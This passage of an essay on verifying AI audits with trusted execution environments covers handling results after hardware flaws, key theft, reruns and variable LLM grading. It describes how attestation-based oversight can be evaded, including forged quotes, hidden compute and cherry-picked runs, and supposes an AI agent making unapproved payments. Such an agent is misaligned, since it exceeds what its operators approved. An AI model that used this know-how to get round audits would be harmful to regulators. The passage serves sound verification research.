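The auditor can first test the flaw's materiality by asking whether he would have accepted the same answer from the same machine if he had known about the flaw on the day of the audit. He would have accepted it if the flaw only exposes data, although he might have kept the logs off that machine. If a key was stolen, he would not have accepted the signature as sufficient evidence.

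| What the auditor finds | What to do with the result |
|---|---|
| The flaw only exposes data | Confirm it, and handle the exposure as a separate incident |
| The flaw could falsify the result, but a neutral host held the machine and an early record exists | Confirm it, with a note about the flaw |
| The flaw could falsify the result, and only one of those safeguards exists | Qualify it, and rerun the audit if an important decision depends on it |
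| The flaw could falsify the result, neither safeguard exists, and the inputs survive | Tell readers to stop relying on it, then rerun the audit |
| The flaw could falsify the result, neither safeguard exists, and the inputs are gone | Withdraw it, unless outside records support it |

To qualify a result, the auditor states what it now depends on. He might write that the count is reliable if nobody at the cloud company tampered with the server on April 1, 2025. As with a historical module, each reader can then decide whether to accept that condition.

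These rules only approximate the odds calculation, and direct evidence of an attack can override them. If Intel revokes a key because somebody misused it, the auditor should not confirm a result signed with that key just because a cloud company held the server. An independent record from well before the key was stolen would still help.

Withdrawing a result means only that the audit no longer supports the claim, not that the agent made unapproved payments or that the developer cheated. The PCAOB's advice to avoid comments about conduct and motives is useful here because an honest developer's result may look exactly like a forged one.

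### A data leak at a cloud company

Suppose the developer ran the March query on April 1, 2025, on a server rented from a large cloud company, which confirms that the chip was in its data center. Suppose also that in November 2026 Intel discloses a flaw, invented for this example, that lets whoever controls the host read a virtual machine's memory but not change it.

The auditor first checks whether the flaw also exposes Intel's signing keys. According to the advisory, it does not, so the count of zero stands. The auditor tells the regulator which flaw he considered and why it doesn't affect the answer. He has no reason to rerun the audit, although Imamura's rule would require a rerun if Intel revoked that platform version.

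Someone who controlled the host could also have read the logs while the query was running, so the auditor also has to inform the developer, who should treat this as a possible breach of confidentiality. The developer should replace any passwords or access tokens in the logs that the agent used. If the logs contained personal data, the developer may have legal duties to the people concerned. It can ask the cloud company who had access to the host at the time, but attacks of this kind leave few traces, so it may never find out whether anyone read the logs.

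Running the query again would not help, because it can't undo a leak. On a server without the fix, it would expose the logs a second time.

### A stolen key at the developer's own site

Now suppose the developer ran the query on a server in its own building. It says it ran the query on April 1, 2025, but nobody recorded the result until the developer sent it to the regulator in January 2026. TEE.fail had been public since October 2025. In November 2026, Intel revokes the server's certificate because somebody has used the server's key to sign quotes on another computer.

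The auditor looks up every result under that certificate, not only the March count. Because the developer held the machine and the March count has no early record, the auditor asks the developer to warn everyone who received the count not to rely on it for now. The warning should explain that the key leaked without suggesting who took it, since a dishonest employee or a previous owner of the processor could have taken it without the developer's knowledge.

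If the developer refuses to send the warning, the auditor can follow the PCAOB's sequence and tell the developer's board first, then the regulator and any other readers he knows about. If the developer also blocks the investigation, the auditor can tell them that he has received information the developer would not help him check. The PCAOB allows such a notice only if the auditor believes the accounts are likely to be misleading, and an AI auditor should be similarly cautious before implying that a count is false.

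In this case, the developer still has the logs and agrees to a rerun. The auditor chooses a cloud company with no stake in the result, requires current firmware, and runs the original query with the original settings. There are three possible outcomes:

- The digest of the logs matches h_S in the old result, and the count is zero again. The auditor issues the new result and, as ISA 560 requires for corrected accounts, mentions the old one and explains why he replaced it.
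- The digest matches, but the count is 3. Since the program, settings and input are the same, one of the two results must be wrong. The auditor repeats the run, and if the count is still 3, he reports that the earlier answer was false.
- The digest does not match. The developer has supplied a different file, so the new count can't confirm the old one. The auditor withdraws the old result unless the developer finds the original file or outside records support the count.

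The old report is useful here even if it was forged. It contained h_S, so the regulator has known since January 2026 which file the developer claimed to have used, and any later change to the file will show up as a mismatch with h_S. To detect earlier changes, the auditor would still need digests made while the agent was working.

### What a rerun needs

Rerunning the audit gives a new answer to the original question, with a new signature and date. It doesn't show whether the old signature was genuine, but if the count is still zero, the regulator can rely on the new result and ignore the old one.

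The input must match exactly. If the developer has moved the logs to a new database and exports them in a different order, the digest will change even though every entry is the same, so the developer has to keep the original file. The settings have to match too.

The original program must still run, which can be difficult after a TCB recovery. For some flaws, the protected program also needs a workaround, so its code and measurement must change. On AMD machines, the measurement normally also covers the virtual machine's firmware, so new firmware can change it even if the query is the same. In either case, the auditor should publish both measurements and explain the difference. Otherwise, readers can't tell a necessary repair from a change that makes the program report a count of zero.

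A program usually depends on libraries written by others, and a software audit may examine those too. Imamura recommends fixing the exact version of each library so that the audit and the build use the same ones. Otherwise, a rerun a year later may examine newer libraries and reach a different verdict on what is supposedly the same program.

A new verdict can also differ from the original even if neither was forged, depending on the type of audit. Imamura contrasts a proof checker, which can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, with fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs and records whether it failed. A proof checker should accept the same proof every time, but a second round of fuzzing may find a bug that the first one missed, even though both reports are genuine.

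### When the inputs or the moment are gone

The developer may have deleted the logs, perhaps because privacy law required it, and the auditor can't reconstruct them from a digest. If the developer recorded a separate digest for each day's log and kept some of the files, the auditor can rerun the query on those. But if 20 of March's 31 daily logs remain, he can report only on those days, and the unapproved payment may have been made on one of the other 11.

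A rerun also can't replace the record of location or energy use in a CACTEE certificate. If a flaw makes such a certificate doubtful, the auditor can recompute statistics about the dataset, but the new run will only show its own location. This is a problem for a company that used the certificate to show that it processed personal data in a permitted country. The auditor would have to look for outside evidence, such as the cloud company's billing records, and withdraw the claim about location if there was none.

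Some reruns are possible in principle but too expensive. Akkus and Rimac point out that confirming which datasets a company used to train a model may require extensive training. The auditor may then have to qualify the result instead of rerunning the audit, even if the company has kept all the data.

### When the answer varies from run to run

Audits of AI models often involve chance, because a language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. The compressed model that Schnabl and colleagues tested scored 51.4 percent on MMLU in the enclave, 52.6 percent on an unprotected machine with the same number of cores, and 48.6 percent on one with twice as many. They attribute the differences to random sampling. The highest and lowest scores differ by four percentage points, or about 20 answers out of 500. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the model would have passed twice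 and failed once without any cheating.

Before seeing the new score, the auditor should decide how large a difference from the original score he will accept. He can reduce the variation between runs by making the model always choose the most likely word, but only if the original audit did the same, because otherwise he is running a different test.

The problem is worse when an AI model does the grading. Suppose the March query uses a language model to judge whether a human approved each payment. Ten of the payments are borderline, and the model flags each of them as unapproved 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. It never flags the rest. The chance of a count of zero is then

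`P(zero) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60`

so an honest rerun would contradict an honest original about 40 percent of the time. A developer who could try three times and submit the best result would get a zero about 94 percent of the time. The auditor should set the number of runs in advance and require the developer to submit all of them. He also needs the same grading model, and its maker may have withdrawn it since the first audit.

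If the runs disagree, a person can settle the matter by reading the payments that any run flagged. The developer would then have to show the auditor at most ten conversations and could keep the rest of the logs private.

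## How should an audit regime prepare for the next break?

The people who write the rules for accepting audit results can estimate how often flaws will appear, though they can't predict which flaw researchers will find next. Intel numbers its TCB recoveries, and the count rose from 17 in February 2024 to 21 in February 2026.

### About twenty recoveries in ten years

Not every recovery affects every processor. Recoveries 18, 20 and 21 brought fixes for the 5th-generation Xeon, while only 18 and 19 brought fixes for the 3rd generation. If Intel continues at this pace, a result that stays on file for ten years will pass through about twenty recoveries. About fifteen of them would affect a processor with the same record as the 5th-generation Xeon:

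`2 recoveries a year × 10 years = 20`

`20 × 3/4 = 15`

Two years is a short period to extrapolate from, and Intel may stop examining the processor before the ten years are over. The pace could also rise. According to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*, Google's engineers used AI models alongside manual review and custom tools to examine TDX in 2025. In five months they found five vulnerabilities and listed 35 other weaknesses and possible improvements. If AI makes such reviews cheaper, reviewers will find more flaws sooner, although fewer may then remain.

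Intel's disclosures of flaws showed no sign of slowing in August 2026. Intel (2026) announced in advisory INTEL-SA-01404 that it planned another recovery because of a TDX flaw on Xeon 6 processors. Flashbots' *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) lists four other TDX advisories from that month.

This creates a lot of work for an auditor. Suppose he issues 100 attested results a year, all on one type of server, and each stays on file for ten years. He will eventually have 1,000 on file. With 1.5 relevant recoveries a year, he may have to make 1,500 decisions a year about old results.

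On the day of each audit, an audit regime should record who held the machine, which versions it ran, where the input file is and when an independent log received the result. After a break, it can use these records to sort the results into groups and make one decision for each group.

### Logs that disappear before the result stops mattering

The auditor can rerun a doubtful audit only if the input still exists, and retention rules can allow it to be deleted too soon. For example, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market (Article 18). The provider must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different period (Article 19). Amendments in 2026 may have changed these periods or the dates from which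 they apply, so a regulator should check the current text.

An audit result that helps to show compliance could form part of the ten-year documentation, but the logs it was based on may be gone after six months. Suppose the developer in the running example had kept the March 2025 logs for only the six-month minimum and deleted them at the end of September. The auditor would have had seven weeks to rerun the query after Intel began recovery 20 on August 12, but the logs would have been gone by the time researchers published TEE.fail on October 28.

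The regulator can instead require the developer to keep an encrypted copy of the exact input file for as long as anyone may rely on the result. The developer encrypts the file with a key K, chooses a random string K₁ of the same length, and computes K₂ so that

`K = K₁ ⊕ K₂`

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The developer keeps K₁, gives K₂ to a custodian such as a notary, and deletes K. Neither part reveals anything about K without the other. If the auditor needs a rerun, the developer and the custodian each send their part to a new TEE, which decrypts the file, compares its digest with h_S and runs the query.

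The original processor should not hold the encryption key. TEEs can encrypt data under a key tied to the chip, but that key is lost if the chip fails, and the break that makes the rerun necessary may also expose it.

Storage is cheap, but keeping personal data for ten years is a risk to the people concerned and may conflict with data protection law. The developer could reduce the risk by keeping only the fields the query needs, such as the time, the amount and the approval record. Somebody would then have to check that the smaller file includes every payment. A program in a TEE could create and attest the smaller file, but a hardware flaw would cast doubt on that step too.

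### Matching precautions to breaks

Keeping the input does nothing about a data leak, and it adds another copy of the logs to protect. Other precautions also help with some breaks and not with others:

| Precaution | After a data leak | After the theft of a key | After tampering with an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | No help | Old forgeries lapse, but the thief can make new ones | The false result lapses |
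| Minimum recovery number | Blocks leaks that Intel has already fixed | Helps only if the update stops the theft | Blocks attacks that Intel has already fixed |
| Archived collateral | No help | Shows which keys Intel had revoked by then | Shows which fixes the machine had |
| Retained input | No help | Allows a rerun | Allows a rerun |
| Early timestamp | No help | Rules out later forgeries | Shows that the audit ended before the attack became public |
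| Second make of processor | Adds a place where data can leak | The thief has to forge both results | The attacker has to tamper with both runs |
| Neutral host | Keeps outsiders away, but not the host's staff | Makes a physical attack by the developer much harder | Keeps the developer from controlling the host |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No help | The proof still stands | The proof still stands |

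### Expiry dates

An expiry date suits a claim about a system that is still in use. For example, a model's benchmark score could expire after a year, and the auditor could then rerun the benchmark on repaired hardware. Repeating a small test would be cheap at the costs that Schnabl and colleagues reported.

Even when results have expiry dates, they still need review after a break, because recoveries come too often. On the 5th-generation Xeon, nine months passed between recoveries 18 and 20, and six months between 20 and 21. Every one-year result issued in those 15 months would have had at least one recovery affect its processor before it expired. A six-month result would have avoided this only if issued in the first three months.

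Expiry works badly for claims about the past. The number of unapproved payments in March 2025 will never change, and if the logs are gone, a regulator who lets the result expire loses evidence she can't replace. She could set a review date for these results instead.

### Minimum versions and patch deadlines

The regulator can require the server's status to be UpToDate under the newest recovery Intel had published by the day of the audit. Intel lets a verifier request the table for a particular recovery, so the 12-month delay in the default table doesn't prevent this. Gloria Z recommends a similar rule for AI governance, under which verifiers treat older firmware as insecure as soon as a flaw is found and patched.

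The burden falls mainly on developers with their own servers, who may have to wait for a motherboard vendor to release a fix. The delays in the SGX.Fail study suggest that many owners would miss a 30-day deadline through no fault of their own. But the audit can usually be postponed, or the developer can rent a repaired server for the day. Large operators sometimes install fixes before a flaw becomes public. Flashbots reported that it had done so on its affected systems in August 2026, although the hosts of one of its services still had to install them.

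The regulator should check the versions herself, because an operator's summary can leave something out. Flashbots gave 1.5.25 as the TDX module version on its repaired systems. On the same day, Intel published INTEL-SA-01436, which describes flaws in module version 1.5.28 and earlier on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors. A server with one of those processors and module 1.5.25 would still have had those flaws, but the Flashbots update doesn't mention the advisory.

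A recovery number can also lag behind the fix. On August 11, 2026, Intel released microcode for the Xeon 6 flaw in INTEL-SA-01404 but said only that a recovery was planned, so a rule requiring the newest recovery would not yet have required this microcode. The delay wouldn't have mattered for the March count, because Intel rated the flaw's effect on integrity as "none", but the next flaw of this kind could be worse. The rules should let the regulator require a particular fix by name. Until the recovery begins, she may have to trust the host's claim that it installed the fix, because the attestation status won't show whether it did. However, no minimum version would have stopped TEE.fail.

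The auditor should also archive that day's verification collateral and record a digest of the files with the result. This takes almost no effort, but it only preserves evidence.

### Timestamps that need renewal

An independent timestamp is the easiest protection against someone who later steals a key and signs a backdated result. Imamura suggests recording audit results in a public append-only ledger that Microsoft researchers and others have proposed for claims about software. The ledger issues a receipt for every claim it records.

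A timestamp is itself a signature, so it loses its value if someone learns to forge the authority's signatures. The auditor can prevent this by getting a new timestamp while the old one is still secure. If H is the old hash function and H′ a newer one, the two timestamps are

`T₁ = signature on ( H(result), first date )`

`T₂ = signature on ( H′(result, T₁), second date )`

If someone breaks the algorithms behind T₁ after the second date, the first date remains credible because T₂ shows that T₁ existed before anyone could have forged it. If the auditor renews only after the break, T₂ shows only that the file existed on the second date. The operator of an append-only log can protect every entry at once by renewing a timestamp on the digest of the whole log.

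Renewing timestamps also prepares for a failure of the attestation signatures. Intel's quotes use ECDSA, a signature scheme that a large enough quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could calculate the private key for any attestation certificate and forge quotes without access to the hardware. An early, renewed timestamp would then be the best evidence that a quote was older than the attack.

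Russinovich and colleagues consider moving attestation to quantum-resistant algorithms conceptually simple. In practice, many parties would have to change their systems together, possibly with new hardware. A regulator who expects to rely on a result for ten years should therefore not assume that its original signature will remain secure that long.

### Two makes of processor

The auditor can run the same query on an Intel server and an AMD server and accept the count only if both agree. A flaw in Intel's TDX module would then affect only one of the two results. Suppose each machine has a 5 percent chance of a break that lets someone falsify the count, a 5 percent chance of a break that leaks the logs, and all these events are independent:

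`both counts falsified: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent`

`logs leaked at least once: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or about 10 percent`

The second machine makes the count much more reliable but almost doubles the risk to the logs. The auditor could avoid most of the added risk by running the query on Intel hardware now, keeping the encrypted input, and using the AMD server only if a break casts doubt on the first result.

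Two makes of secure hardware may not break independently, because attacks on the memory bus, which require physical access to the machine, work against both. Using two makes therefore helps most when two unrelated companies host the machines.

Intel and AMD are also both American companies. Gloria Z argues that countries verifying a treaty would probably not accept hardware whose vendors are all headquartered in one country. There are few alternatives. Arm, a British company, has designed a comparable technology, but Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues knew of no widely available processor that supported it when they wrote *Proof of Cloud* (2025).

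### Proving where the machine is

The best precaution against TEE.fail is a neutral host, which keeps the developer away from the server. A standard quote lacks evidence of the server's location, which three projects try to supply.

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the processor's attestation with a signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that records which software a server has started. The cloud company certifies the TPM. *Mind the Gap* describes the procedure for a rented physical server:

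1. As the server starts, an Intel feature measures its firmware, operating system and other host software, and stores the measurements in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match the approved ones.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a digest of the corresponding public key into its own quote.
4. The verifier sends fresh random numbers, receives a quote and a TPM signature, and checks that they belong together.

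A developer could run the query on a server in its basement and forward the TPM requests to a genuine cloud server. The key in the quote won't match the cloud server's TPM, or the extra delay may reveal the forwarding. The verifier has to send the random numbers for this test while the machine is running. A regulator who opens the file years later can't repeat it, so the auditor should run the test during the audit and store the replies with the result.

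DCEA also checks the host's software, which matters for attacks by a malicious hypervisor. But cloud companies must give customers access to the TPM, and some may not want to reveal details of their systems. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. AMD's SEV-SNP doesn't yet provide the runtime measurements that the design requires.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. Each server has an identity number, which the hardware includes in its quotes. The cloud company signs a statement that the server with this number belongs to it, and the verifier checks that the number in the quote matches the one in the statement. The number stays the same when Intel carries out a TCB recovery, so the cloud company can install fixes without issuing new statements. POE shows who owns the server but not which hypervisor it runs.

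A POE statement is also only as reliable as the cloud company's records. According to *Mind the Gap*, someone who stole a server and restarted it without a factory reset could keep producing acceptable evidence until the statement expired or the company revoked it. A dishonest operator could also hand over a server without resetting it.

The third project is an alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, that keeps a registry of approved machines. People inspect each machine and confirm which company controls it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only this manual level is in use. Inspecting every processor is slow, and outsiders can't yet search the registry. The essay also reports that Intel has not released the tools for POE and that nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD.

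A regulator who can't use any of these today can ask the cloud company to confirm in writing that it owned the chip and had it in a guarded building on the day of the audit. She should get this confirmation during the audit, because the company may have replaced the server by the time someone finds a flaw.

### How operators responded to TEE.fail

Companies that depended on TEEs had to decide in 2025 whether a valid quote was still enough. Chuang and colleagues attacked several systems, including a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, a Flashbots network that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TEEs. Flashbots responded that the real network needed no changes. Its operators may use only cloud environments that Flashbots has approved, so they have no physical access to the memory. BuilderNet also accepts connections only from approved internet addresses, so a forged quote would not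 be enough to join.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reviews the published responses of networks that rely on secure hardware and finds that every network either already had some control besides attestation or added one. None promised to keep admitting anyone with a valid attestation quote. Secret, for example, now lets servers on Microsoft's Azure join without individual approval because Azure vouches for them. Any other server needs a place on an approved list or a vote by the network.

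These lists bring back the trust in operators that TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. One reader of the essay asked whether its message was that TEEs don't work and people should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that the attacks require possession of the machine, which a large cloud company can prevent. The author accepted that relying on a few companies is a drawback, and saw POE and the Proof of Cloud registry as ways to let smaller hosts take part.

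Rezabek and colleagues point out that users of cloud TEEs were already relying on the company's concern for its reputation to prevent such attacks.

The criticism is more serious for a blockchain open to anonymous participants than for a regulator, who can choose a host, sign a contract with it and hold it responsible. But a regulator shouldn't assume that every cloud company is neutral. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models and have invested in other AI companies, so they may compete with the developer or own part of it.

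A government can also put pressure on a host. According to the essay, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are secret demands for records that the recipient may not tell its customer about. The essay's scenario, in which officials obtain both the cloud company's cooperation and the chip maker's keys, is speculative, but it is still a reason not to send another country's sensitive logs to an American host without further protection.

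### Should high-stakes audits use TEEs at all?

The case against TEEs is strongest when the audited party is powerful and has the machines in its possession. Gloria Z considers a treaty that limits the development of dangerous AI. The inspected country would control the data centers, might influence a chip maker, and would have much more to gain from cheating than a company that wants to hide a payment. Extracting a key from the memory bus would be one of its easier options. Gloria Z concludes that today's TEEs are too vulnerable for this setting, but thinks the flaws can be fixed and favors open hardware designs that outsiders can inspect.

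A TEE can also leave a gap when nobody has broken it. Its attestation covers one virtual machine, and the operator can start another that does something forbidden. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1 percent of its capacity:

`100 GPUs × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second`

`10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days`

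A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a strict limit of 10²⁴ total operations. The hidden GPUs would reach it in less than four months, while every attestation from the declared machines remained correct.

The argument for still using trusted execution environments (TEEs) is that the alternatives disclose more or cost more. An inspector who reads the logs doesn't have to trust a processor, but sees everything in them, including personal data and trade secrets. Gloria Z warns that governments could use AI safety to justify mass surveillance, and values TEEs because they can enforce rules without showing users' conversations to an inspector.

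Zero-knowledge proofs protect the logs and don't depend on the processor's secrets, but they take far more computing. Suppose producing a proof takes 10,000 times as long as the computation itself, a figure chosen only for illustration:

`simple query: 0.1 seconds × 10,000 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes`

`language model audit: 10 hours × 10,000 = 100,000 hours, or about 11 years`

The March query only counts payments without a recorded approval, so it could be simple enough for a proof. The developer would produce a proof that the file with digest h_S contains no such payment, and the auditor would store it with the attested result. If the hardware later broke, the proof would still support the count. Imamura notes that somebody would have to rewrite the query as mathematical constraints, often in a special programming language, or use a slower, more general system. The effort is worthwhile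 for a small but important claim.

The regulator can require stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. In the earlier calculation, odds of 100 to 1 required q, the chance of a favorable result from a non-compliant developer, to be at most 0.04. If she requires 1,000 to 1, the limit falls to 0.004. She could hardly justify such a low value for a server in the developer's own building, so for a decision this important she should require evidence that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as the payment company's records, a zero-knowledge proof or an inspector who reads the logs under a duty of confidentiality. For a routine check, an attested result from a neutral host may be enough, and asking for the full logs would expose more information than the decision justifies.

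### A model clause

The regulator and the developer should agree before the audit on what happens after a break. Once a flaw is public, a developer with a favorable result has a reason to delay, so an affected result should lose its standing unless somebody acts. The agreement also has to cover physical attacks that the chip maker considers out of scope, because Intel never started a recovery for one such attack, TEE.fail. The deadlines below are suggestions. Ninety days should normally be long enough to rent a repaired server and repeat an audit, even if the developer is still waiting for a new BIOS for its own machine.

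1. This clause applies when the chip maker publishes an advisory covering the platform that signed a result, when it revokes a certificate on which the result depends, or when researchers publish a practical attack on that platform. The end of the chip maker's support does not trigger this clause.
2. The auditor who issued the result is responsible for reviewing it. The developer must supply the retained input file on request and pay for any rerun.
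3. The auditor must publish a list of affected results within 10 working days of the trigger, and must confirm, qualify or withdraw each result within 90 days.
4. A result remains valid if the auditor finds that the flaw could only expose data. Every other affected result is suspended from the trigger until the auditor's decision, and nobody may base a new decision on it during that time. If the auditor has not confirmed or qualified the result after 90 days, it counts as withdrawn.
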